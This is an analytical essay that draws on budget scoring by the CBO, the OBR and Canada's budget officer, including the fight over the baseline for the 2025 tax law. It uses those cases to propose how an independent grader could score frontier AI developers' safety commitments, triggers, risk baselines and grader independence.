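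More access narrowed the disagreement but didn't end it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a broader assessment, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is near the middle of that range. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public couldn't weigh them because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

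The next day, however, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the same evidence made it look as though Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra, a METR researcher, had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted report.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. That was 118 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Zinner notes that Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

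The declaration was voluntary and went further than the evidence from existing models required. But Anthropic made it after greatly weakening the consequences of declaring, since the new policy didn't oblige it to stop work simply because it had met the threshold. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have said the same under the old policy. Still, a scorer should expect a trade-off in which companies are more honest about meeting a threshold when the consequences are weaker.

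The declaration's requirements are also unsettled. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. The trigger has been pulled, but the declaration rested on future models, so Anthropic has not named a model to which that duty applies. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

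### A scoring rule for triggers

A scorer could estimate two probabilities for each triggered commitment:

- If the trigger were met, how likely is it that outsiders could tell in time?
- If they could tell, how likely is it that the promised action would follow?

Multiplying the two gives the share of credit the commitment earns. The scorer applies this share to what the action would be worth if it were certain, so a halt in development can still earn more points than a report.

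The numbers below are only illustrations, but they show how the rule treats the cases above.

| Commitment | Outsiders can tell | Action follows | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go cuts | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind, twice the 2020–2024 rate | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind, "historical rates" | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| xAI, "would" | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| xAI, "may" | 40% | 30% | 12% |
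| Anthropic, automated research | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The pay-as-you-go law gets almost no credit despite its clarity, because Congress has never let the cuts happen. Google DeepMind loses more than half its credit because of its new wording, and it would lose as much for any other change that left outsiders unsure. Anthropic does best partly because its promised actions are fairly easy to take. Those actions would also be worth fewer points than a halt, so Anthropic's 40 percent could yield fewer points than another company's 25 percent.

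A scorer can test the first probability. It could invent several cases in which a trigger has clearly been met, write up the evidence that the developer would normally publish, and mix them with cases in which the trigger hasn't been met. Outside experts would then judge each case without knowing which was which. If they recognised only three of ten crossings, the scorer would set the probability at 30 percent, or lower if they also raised many false alarms. Better access would raise the figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access like that of the company's own risk staff, and Anthropic could gain credit by carrying it out.

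The second probability is harder to estimate, because most developers have little or no record of triggers being met. Until they do, a scorer could start from the wording and from who can cancel the action. "Will" should get a higher probability than "may", and a step that needs an outsider's consent to cancel should get a higher one than a step the chief executive can drop. The scorer should then revise the estimate quickly as cases come in. After Congress had waived its cuts three or four times, the next waiver was easy to predict without a model.

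A scorer that gives full credit for every promise is assuming a 100 percent chance that the company will keep it, which is a worse guess than most. Companies will still object to an outsider estimating how likely they are to keep their promises.

### Can a precise threshold be precisely wrong?

A rule that rewards checkable triggers could push developers towards numbers that are easy to check but don't matter much. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, which would have required stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for the safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. The 2023 policy also required tests to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next threshold. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed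 its tests to establish that margin, and it later said its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

Anthropic also argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or set off alarms too early. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had a similar fault. It set exact deficit limits, but deficits rise in recessions, when deep cuts do the most harm, so Congress had to add ways to suspend the limits.

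The objection is right about single numbers, so the rule needs a third probability, which is how likely the trigger is to trip if the danger is real. An exact score on one test might do badly on this probability and well on visibility, while a vague phrase might do the opposite.

| Trigger | Trips if danger is present | Outsiders can tell | Action follows | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
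| A fixed score on one test | 40% | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| "Substantially accelerating" | 80% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Several published indicators, any of which forces an outside ruling | 75% | 70% | 60% | 32% |

On these made-up figures, the flawed number still works better than the vague phrase, though a worse test could reverse that. The third design works better than both because it doesn't rely on the numbers alone. For example, a developer could promise that if any indicator showed research going 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, an outside panel would get the data and rule within 30 days on whether the threshold had been met. If the panel couldn't decide, the developer would have to act as though the threshold had been met. An indicator set too low would then lead to a month of review instead of a needless pause.

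Developers would still need to correct bad thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the line or find another way to ignore it. He would rather companies honour the threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, since that is the purpose of committing in advance. He accepts that they must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the bar for doing so is much too low, especially when a release is pending.

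A scorer can raise that bar by controlling when a change takes effect. A developer could rewrite a threshold at any time, but the scorer would keep applying the old wording to every model already in training or in use. The new wording would apply only to later models, and only after an outside reviewer had agreed that it was at least as likely to catch the danger. Anthropic's July revision might well pass such a review, but it couldn't have affected the verdict on models Anthropic was already running that month.

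## Which baseline should a commitment be measured against?

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, would add $3,394 billion to deficits through 2034 against a current-law baseline, which assumes that tax cuts expire on schedule. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports that the same law reduces deficits by $366 billion against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that the 2017 tax cuts would have continued anyway.

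The choice of baseline can change the verdict on an AI developer just as much. Several safety frameworks compare a model's danger with the danger competitors' models already pose, so a developer can look safer when those models become more dangerous.

### Where $3.8 trillion went

Suppose a family pays $10,000 in tax this year and will owe $12,500 next year, when a temporary tax cut expires. Congress passes a bill that keeps the tax cut and adds a new deduction worth $300, so the family will owe $9,700. The same bill costs the government $2,800 when measured against current law, under which the tax cut expires, and $300 when measured against current policy, under which it continues.

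The gap between the two scores of the 2025 law is $3,394 billion plus $366 billion, or $3,760 billion. Nearly all of it is the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts, which the American Action Forum, a policy institute, had put at $3.8 trillion while the Senate was still working on its budget plan. If deficits under current law would have come to a round $20 trillion, the arithmetic looks like this, in trillions of dollars:

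| | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deficits without the new law | 20.00 | 23.76 |
| Effect of the new law | +3.39 | −0.37 |
| Deficits with the new law | 23.39 | 23.39 |

The government borrows the same amount in both columns. The current-policy baseline moves the cost of the old tax cuts from the second row to the first, where nobody has to vote for it.

The law could be scored as a saving because it also cut spending, mostly on health care. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that, against current policy, the Senate's late-June draft would reduce revenue by $829 billion and spending by $1,336 billion, lowering deficits by $508 billion. The spending cuts were large enough to pay for the new tax cuts, but not for the old ones as well. Against current law, the draft would have reduced revenue by about $4.5 trillion and added nearly $3.3 trillion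 to deficits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025).

The Senate also applied its current-policy baseline inconsistently. It assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue, but that the bill's own temporary tax cuts would not. The new deductions for tips and overtime expire after 2028, so the score counted no revenue loss from them after that. This is partly why the draft's revenue loss shrank from $167 billion in 2028 to $33 billion in 2030. Republicans chose both treatments, and both made the bill look cheaper.

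### Who had the power to choose?

The baseline decided whether the bill could pass by simple majority. The Senate had limited the Finance Committee's part of the bill, which contained the tax cuts, to $1.5 trillion of added deficits over ten years. The rules for this kind of bill also forbid adding to deficits after that. On 29 June, CBO's director answered questions about both limits from Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. The letter, the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), gives these answers:

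| | CBO's January 2025 baseline | The chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Increase of nearly $3.5 trillion | Decrease of $0.3 trillion |
| Increase in deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

So the Finance Committee's part broke both limits on one baseline and neither on the other.

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had claimed the power to choose the baseline that spring. In a committee statement, *Chairman Graham*, he said, "I have determined that current policy will be the budget baseline regarding taxation." He relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which the Senate enforces its limits using spending and revenue levels based on the Budget Committee's estimates. The budget resolution that Congress passed in April also let the chairman adjust the baseline for current tax policy.

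Democrats wanted the Senate's parliamentarian, its nonpartisan adviser on rules, to hear both parties on whether this was allowed. Deseret News (2025) reports that Republicans turned down the meeting. John Thune, the majority leader, then formally objected to the Republicans' own bill so that the presiding officer could settle the matter by rejecting the objection. The presiding officer ruled that whoever presides must rely on the Budget Committee's figures. The Hill reports that under this ruling, an objection to the bill's effect on the budget could succeed only if Graham agreed that the bill broke the rules.

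On 30 June the Senate upheld two such rulings, each by 53 votes to 47 (Congressional Record, 2025). Graham told the Senate that nobody was overruling the parliamentarian, because she had said the choice belonged to the chairman.

CBO responded by publishing both scores, the one using the chairman's baseline on 28 June and the one using its own a day later, and said clearly who had made the adjustments. It could hardly have dropped its own baseline, since the budget laws of 1974 and 1985 set out how it must build one. In the letter to Merkley, the figures using CBO's baseline are in the main text and those using the chairman's are in footnotes.

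Each party then quoted the score it preferred. Merkley had the letter printed in the record. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Finance Committee, cited the saving of about $507 billion and said that CBO always gives members the scores they ask for. Even with both scores published, the Senate used the more flattering one to enforce its budget limits. But senators knew the other figure when they voted, and anyone who looks up the law today will find it.

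### Was current policy a fair baseline?

Republicans had a reasonable case. People were already paying the lower rates, so most would have experienced the expiry as a tax increase. Thune said the bill prevented a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. A party that prefers tax cuts to spending programmes can also fairly object that CBO's baseline treats renewing most large spending programmes as costing nothing, but counts the full cost of renewing an income tax cut.

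Their precedents were weaker. Graham pointed to Democratic chairmen who had changed baselines for a farm bill in 2008 and for Head Start, a preschool programme, in 2022. Thune added that the Obama administration had described the 2012 extension of President Bush's tax cuts in terms of current policy. Merkley replied that no chairman had ever used such a baseline for a reconciliation bill. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025) adds that the official estimate of the 2012 extension used current law and put the cost at $4 trillion.

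The best argument for using current law as the baseline is that Republicans had already benefited from the expiry dates, which kept the 2017 score down. If renewing the cuts is then scored as free, the cost of the later years never appears in any score. Suppose Congress passes a one-year tax cut that scores at $100 billion. If Congress renews it every year and each renewal is measured against current policy, the renewals score zero. After ten years the government has given up $1 trillion at an official cost of $100 billion.

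Ritz and Kilander (2025) make a broader objection in their title, *Congressional Republicans Take Dangerous Step Towards Ending Budget Enforcement*. In a joint letter that the House Budget Committee Democrats quote, budget experts from both sides of politics similarly argued that budget limits are useless if Congress can choose its own score.

Either baseline would be defensible if Congress used it every time. The gimmick was to score the original 2017 tax cuts against current law and their extension against current policy. Using current policy both times would have treated the 2017 law as permanent from the start and made its score much worse, while using current law both times would have counted the full cost of the extension.

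### Five baselines in AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers have no agreed baseline to depart from. Their frameworks use at least five, sometimes several in the same document:

| Baseline | Example | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| None: the absolute level of risk | Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" | The developer's own models and safeguards |
| Competitors' models | Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards | What competitors do |
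| Existing tools | Meta's 2025 framework | Any new tool, including the developer's last model |
| The tools of a fixed past year | 2021 for OpenAI, 2023 for Anthropic | Only the new model |
| The developer's own earlier promises | Anthropic's changelog | Which earlier version the reader picks |

A baseline of existing tools shifts over time, because each new model becomes one of the tools that later models are measured against. It still seems a natural choice, since a model that only repeats what a textbook explains adds little danger. Meta's framework of February 2025, which the company replaced in April 2026, covered only catastrophic outcomes that attackers couldn't already bring about with existing tools and resources.

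Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of AI models adds 3 percentage points. A developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that adds at least 5 points. If the developer compares each model with the one before, no model reaches the threshold, even though the novice's chance rises to 13 percent after four generations. If it compares each model with the tools of 2021, the second generation reaches the threshold, because the chance has then risen by 6 points in total.

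OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology threshold by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Anthropic uses a similar fixed baseline in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

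A fixed baseline year also has a drawback, because it becomes less useful for judging any particular model over time. By 2030, nearly every new model might help far more than the tools of 2021 did, including models that add almost nothing to what is freely available by then. A developer deciding whether to release one of those models would need to know what its release would change. So a scorer needs a fixed baseline to measure how far the danger has grown and a current one to measure what a single decision adds.

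### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The last row of this table is the case that the commitments leave out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
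| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Several developers are close together and one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

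The missing case is probably the most dangerous one, and it's also where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it's in.

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research makes the first row more relevant. Zinner notes that the announcement rested on future models. If one of them is imminent, half of the condition for delay is met. The other half requires clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which Anthropic can't inspect, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that the promise to delay applied.

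OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, starts with firm requirements and allows the company to relax them. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

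Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many other developers would have to do so or how similar their measures would have to be.

### What happens when a competitor loosens its safeguards?

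Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds to what other developers' models already pose. It can fall while the developer's absolute risk stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get an AI model to help them build a dangerous weapon. In the first year, developer A's model helps 20 of them. Developer B's model helps 5, all of whom could also have used A's.

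In the second year, B loosens its safeguards, and its model would now help 100 people, including 18 of the 20 that A's would help. In the third year, A loosens its safeguards too. Its model would then help 99 people, 95 of whom could also use B's.

| People who could get help from | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model (A's absolute risk) | 20 | 20 | 99 |
| B's model | 5 | 100 | 100 |
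| At least one of the two | 20 | 102 | 104 |
| A's model only (A's marginal risk) | 15 | 2 | 4 |

A did nothing between the first and second years, but its marginal risk fell by 87 percent. In the third year, A's model helped five times as many people as it did at the start, but its marginal risk was only about a quarter of its starting level. A scorer who published only marginal risk would report that A had become much safer.

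Rules like OpenAI's might even allow A's change in the third year. A could announce it, point out that 99 is still fewer than 100, and argue that raising the total from 102 to 104 isn't a meaningful increase.

Marginal risk also leaves no developer accountable for most of the danger. In the third year, A adds 4 people and B adds 5. The other 95 can get help from either model, so they count towards neither developer's marginal risk. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make little difference.

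### Does one company's restraint lower the total?

Developers have a good reason to care about marginal risk. If A withdrew its model in the second year, the number of people who could get help would fall only from 102 to 100. A would give up its income and its place at the front of the field. If Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment is right, A would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Those losses could easily outweigh the benefit of two fewer people being able to get help.

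This argument is stronger than the case for the Senate's baseline. Congress wrote the expiry dates in 2017 and had the power to keep or change them in 2025, so it couldn't treat the continuing tax cuts as outside its control. Anthropic doesn't control what its competitors release, so it may be right that some of the danger will exist whatever it does.

But the argument assumes that competitors won't react, much as a conventional budget estimate holds the economy's total output fixed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that A's withdrawal would lead B to restore its old safeguards, either out of shame or because regulators forced it to. If B did restore them, the number of people who could get help would fall to 5. On average, A's withdrawal would then lower the number from 102 to 90.5, a reduction of 11.5 instead of 2. B could also react in the opposite way, using A's absence to win customers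 and move faster. Nobody knows these probabilities, but leaving them out means assuming that one company's example has no effect on the others.

Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse, and relative standards make that easy. Once developer A has loosened its safeguards in response to B, B can cite A as a reason to loosen its own, and a third developer can cite both. Each step adds little to the existing risk, and a clause that refers only to competitors sets no limit on how far this can go. Tightening is harder to start, because the first company to do it bears the full burden and barely reduces the total risk.

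Anthropic's appendix also creates some pressure in the other direction, because the company promises to keep up if competitors become safer. In the example, if B brought its number back down to 5 and could show that this was safe enough, A would have to match it or delay. The standard can therefore rise as well as fall, but it rises only if a competitor improves first and can prove it. Evidence that a competitor is safe is usually harder to get than evidence that it isn't, because outsiders can demonstrate a failure with a single successful attack.

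Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". So it had weakened a commitment because of a prediction about its competitors. The prediction may be right, but other developers can now cite Anthropic's policy when they make the same prediction.

### Putting the results side by side

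CBO's two scores suggest that a scorer can report both absolute and marginal risk instead of choosing one as the true measure. Absolute risk is how dangerous a developer's model is with its current safeguards, and marginal risk is how much the risk would change if that developer alone withdrew the model. The scorer should publish both in the same table, along with the total for all developers, so that nobody can quote a small marginal figure without the large total beside it.

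If the scorer also gives an overall grade, it should base the grade on absolute risk. Otherwise A would get a better grade in the second year because B had behaved badly. The marginal figure would still be useful to a government deciding whether to restrict one company or the whole industry. In the second year, it would show that a rule for A alone would achieve almost nothing.

The scorer also has to fix its baselines before it sees the frameworks it will grade. For the marginal figure, it has to publish a list of the competing models and other tools it will count, with a cut-off date, and use the same list for every developer. If a powerful new model comes out during a grading round, the scorer can publish an extra result that includes it alongside the original. If a developer asks for a different baseline, as Graham did, the scorer could calculate that result too, but it would label it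 as the developer's choice and put it below its own.

Neither figure would show that a developer had gradually weakened its promises, so the scorer needs an earlier version of each framework as a third reference. If a developer revises its framework six times and makes it 5 percent weaker each time, every new version looks much like the last one, but the sixth revision is 26 percent weaker than the original.

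The choice of that earlier version could also be gamed, since a critic could pick the strictest version a company ever published and the company could pick the loosest. Using the same date for every company would be fairer. If the scorer chose 31 December 2025, it would compare Anthropic's current policy with version 2.2, OpenAI's with its April 2025 framework, and Meta's with its February 2025 framework. In later years, the scorer would keep using those versions and could add newer ones for comparison.

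For Anthropic, the comparison would give a mixed result. Anthropic has replaced the absolute promise in version 2.2 with weaker promises to delay that mostly depend on competitors. The regular risk reports and the rules for outside review are new and count as improvements. The scorer should list the two kinds of change separately, because a better report doesn't replace a promise to stop.

A developer may also have good reason to drop an old promise. If later research shows that a threshold was pointless, the developer shouldn't lose credit forever for correcting it. The comparison with the earlier version should therefore record what changed and why, but only the absolute result should affect the grade. That result won't get worse if the dropped promise did nothing to reduce risk.

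Anthropic's current policy already requires part of this. For each type of threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This rule is meant to prevent the excuse that thezvi summarises as "because you should see the other guy".

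If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

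These are good rules, and stricter than OpenAI's, which require an announcement but no regular account of absolute risk. They make it harder for Anthropic to use its competitors' risk to excuse its own. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the marginal argument played a major role. It can also redact parts of the public report and change the rules by revising its policy. CBO, by contrast, published its own score in June 2025 because the law specified how to build its baseline, and Graham could add a second baseline but couldn't remove the first.

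## What makes a scorer independent, and how is independence lost?

A scorer is independent if the people who dislike a number can't change it, hold it back or punish whoever produced it. That depends on who holds a handful of powers:

| | CBO | OBR | Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints the head | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | The chancellor, if MPs on the Treasury Committee consent | The cabinet, if both houses of Parliament approve |
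| Dismisses the head | Either chamber, by resolution | The chancellor, with the same consent | The cabinet, for cause and at Parliament's request |
| Pays | Congress, year by year | The Treasury | Parliament |
| Sets the method | Congress, its Budget Committees and CBO | The OBR, but the Treasury writes the fiscal rules it tests | The officer |
| May publish | CBO | The OBR | Only the officer |
| Can abolish the body | Congress | Parliament | Parliament |

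Politicians can influence all three bodies in some way. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles meant to limit that influence. It recommends leaders chosen on merit, fixed terms that don't follow the electoral cycle, written rules for dismissal, and enough money for the job, preferably committed for several years. It also recommends outside evaluation, because a body that holds governments to account should be accountable too. The IMF keeps a dataset of about fifty fiscal councils that records similar features, such as legal independence, protected funding and access to information. CBO looks weaker on such features than its reputation suggests. It needs new funding every year, and the law doesn't require the House or Senate to give a reason for dismissing its director.

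These safeguards protect against outside influence. Capture happens when the party being scored gains influence over the scorer, for instance by paying its fees. Client pressure comes from whoever orders the score and wants a particular answer. For CBO, the two overlap because members of Congress both write the bills and receive the estimates. But a scorer's own opinions can also bias a score without any outside pressure, and protection from dismissal makes that bias harder to correct. Published methods and outside review are the remedies for it.

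### Hungary's strong law

Hungary's first fiscal council started work in 2009 with good legal protection. Parliament elected its three members for nine-year terms that couldn't be renewed, and a staff of economists made its forecasts and cost estimates. The council criticised the budget plans of the new government that took office in May 2010. By the end of that year, the governing majority had cut nearly all of the council's funding, and it had no staff left.

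The new council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president. The constitution that took effect in 2012 gave it a veto over the budget, which neither CBO nor the OBR has. But it had almost no analysts of its own, so it had little ability to check the government's figures. Someone comparing the two councils by their legal powers could easily rank the new one higher.

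The council's nine-year terms did not protect its budget. The council was also less than two years old, and few people outside government had come to rely on its numbers. A new scorer of AI commitments would be in the same position at first, whatever legal protections it had.

### The attacks on CBO

CBO has been harshly criticised but has kept its staff and powers. In June 2025 it estimated that the House version of the tax bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits through 2034. President Trump called it a "very hostile" organisation run by Democrats, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Econbrowser's *“First thing we do, let’s kill all the beancounters” Part 3*. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had been a Treasury official under President George W. Bush.

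In January 2026, Cory Mills, a Republican congressman from Florida, submitted the resolution *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) to the House, which sent it to the Budget Committee. Five days later, his office's *Congressman Cory Mills Introduces the "China Budget Act"* (2026) announced a bill to fire CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, and rename the agency the "China Budget Office". The announcement accuses CBO of playing down the growth that tax cuts produce, underestimating the cost of Democratic policies and failing to show how it reaches its conclusions.

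The complaint about growth raises a real question about whether to use conventional or dynamic scoring, but CBO did make a dynamic estimate for the House version of the tax bill. CBO's accuracy reviews also show errors in both directions, which are hard to explain by a consistent partisan bias.

The next test will come when the director's term ends on 3 January 2027 under the U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment*. Republicans give up control of Congress at the same time, after the midterm elections. The leaders of the new Congress will probably choose the next director. Under the law, they must ignore party affiliation, and Swagel may stay until they have appointed someone.

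The president has no part in that choice, but he does nominate the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO has found that the Trump administration repeatedly broke the law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the GAO for 15 years. A term that long protects a bad appointee from pressure as much as a good one. The head of the GAO can sue the administration over withheld money, so Ueland could have to decide whether to take his former colleagues to court. Democrats call the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that it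 still faced obstacles in the Senate on 24 November.

Congress can also influence CBO through the methods CBO uses, and less visibly than when the Senate imposed its own baseline in 2025. For example, CBO told the House Budget Committee that it could include interest costs in most estimates, but would need the committees' direction to include them in estimates used for enforcement.

CBO also consults them on awkward cases. In 2022, it asked whether its baseline should assume that Congress would provide the large sums in a new infrastructure law again every year. It then applied the general rule in the budget law, which raised projected spending by $839 billion over 2022–2032, and published that figure. Asking the client was reasonable here because a written rule settled the question and readers could see how much the decision changed the projection. A scorer that took the same advice in private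 would be much harder to trust.

### Should a scorer publish its models?

Outsiders can't tell a biased estimate from an unwelcome one unless they can check the work. *A Good Start*, a post on the blog libertylensecon, argues that neither CBO nor the Joint Committee on Taxation lets them check enough. By the post's count, CBO had published six sets of code by summer 2025 and has now published 24 in total, including models of tariffs, energy permits and Social Security's trust funds. The post credits CBO for this but notes that readers still can't trace an estimate from these models to a final score. It calls the Joint Committee "a black box", although the committee's revenue estimates can determine whether a tax bill may pass by simple majority. The post calls for Congress to pass the CBO Show Your Work Act, which members have introduced regularly since 2017, and to extend it to the Joint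 Committee.

CBO says it doesn't release all of its models and data mainly because the law forbids some of those disclosures. Its models use tax records, health data and business information that it has promised to protect. Even if it released only the model, users could sometimes combine it with published projections to infer the confidential inputs. Preparing code for outsiders also takes analysts away from estimates, and CBO already gets more requests than its staff can handle.

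These reasons justify holding back some models, but not everything. Outsiders can already reproduce CBO's projections of health insurance premiums, and the Yale Budget Lab used CBO's code for taxes on capital to build its own open model.

Publishing a budget scorer's model could make gaming easier, because a bill's sponsor could test many versions of a clause and keep the one that scores best. But committee staff can already get private estimates of their drafts, and publication would also let the bill's opponents use the model to find clauses written to exploit it. A grader of AI models has more reason for secrecy, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on the answers. The grader could still publish its method, scores and reasons while withholding the questions still in use.

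### Vacancies in Canada and Britain

Canada's budget office stopped publishing in March 2026 because it had no Parliamentary Budget Officer, though no one had attacked the office. Yves Giroux's seven-year term had ended the previous September, and the government had appointed Jason Jacques for six months. On the day Jacques's term ended, BNN Bloomberg's *The clock is ticking for Ottawa* (2026) reported that the office couldn't publish reports or take requests without an officer. The next day, the office confirmed in its *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it had stopped doing both.

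The gap lasted 51 days, until 22 April, when the office announced its new head in *Annette Ryan appointed Parliamentary Budget Officer* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, asks why the government took so long even though everyone knew when Giroux's term would end. The delay may have been carelessness, but a government that wanted to silence the office could get the same result by delaying the appointment on purpose.

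Jacques told MPs, in a hearing published by the House of Commons of Canada, that he had asked the OECD to review the office. The OECD praised the office's work but warned that repeated delays and interim heads put its independence at risk. An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please the people who will fill it. According to Lord (2026), Jacques proposed that the law give the mandate to the office instead of the officer so that work could continue between appointments. CBO has much the same protection because its deputy director takes over during a vacancy.

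Jacques showed no sign of trying to please anyone. In autumn 2025 he called the federal government's financial outlook "stupefying", and Weekly Voice's *Ottawa's Fiscal Watchdog Goes Dark* describes his whole tenure in terms of that candour. When a scorer shows that debt is growing faster than the economy, readers can check the figures, but they can't check a personal reaction like "stupefying". Such language gets attention, but it makes it easier for a government to treat the scorer as another opponent.

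Richard Hughes, the chair of Britain's OBR, resigned on 1 December 2025 over a mistake by the office. On 26 November, outsiders had been able to open its analysis of the budget before the chancellor presented the budget to Parliament. The OBR published its inquiry, *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), the day Hughes resigned. Coast FM's *OBR chief Richard Hughes resigns after budget leak investigation* reports that the inquiry blamed badly configured software, found no evidence of a hostile cyberattack or connivance by staff, and called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's history.

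The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, as MPs complained in the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). They approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July, and he spoke for the OBR at the October budget (Alencar, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*, 2026). The vacancy was far longer than Canada's but did less damage, because the law gives responsibility for the OBR's work to a committee of three, and two members remained when Hughes left.

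The mistake did reduce the OBR's control over publication. As an interim arrangement, the OBR has been using the government's website alongside its own, as it explains in *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026). Its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives a government web address as the place to find the report, so the government now hosts the OBR's assessment of its budget. This is probably safer, and the risk of interference is small while the OBR keeps its own site.

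The OBR had critics before the leak, and the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into its performance and independence soon afterwards. The committee concluded that politicians should stop blaming the OBR for hard tax and spending decisions, according to Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026). Chancellors choose their own fiscal rules, but if the public thinks the forecaster sets taxes, a government can gain votes by attacking it.

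### Conflicts of interest among AI graders

No AI developer appoints the head of the Future of Life Institute or can cut its budget, so the institute is well placed to resist capture. Its weakness as an independent scorer is that it has its own opinions about AI and campaigns for them. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

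The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has ten indicators of Information Sharing, including whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. If an expert gave all ten equal weight, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, or up to 0.07 points. That is small, but more than the 0.02 points by which OpenAI missed a C+.

The survey indicator at least rewards a company for providing information, while the indicator on the statement rewards it for agreeing with its grader. A developer could run excellent tests, publish everything and still think a ban is a mistake. The institute could easily fix this by listing endorsements next to the grades without counting them.

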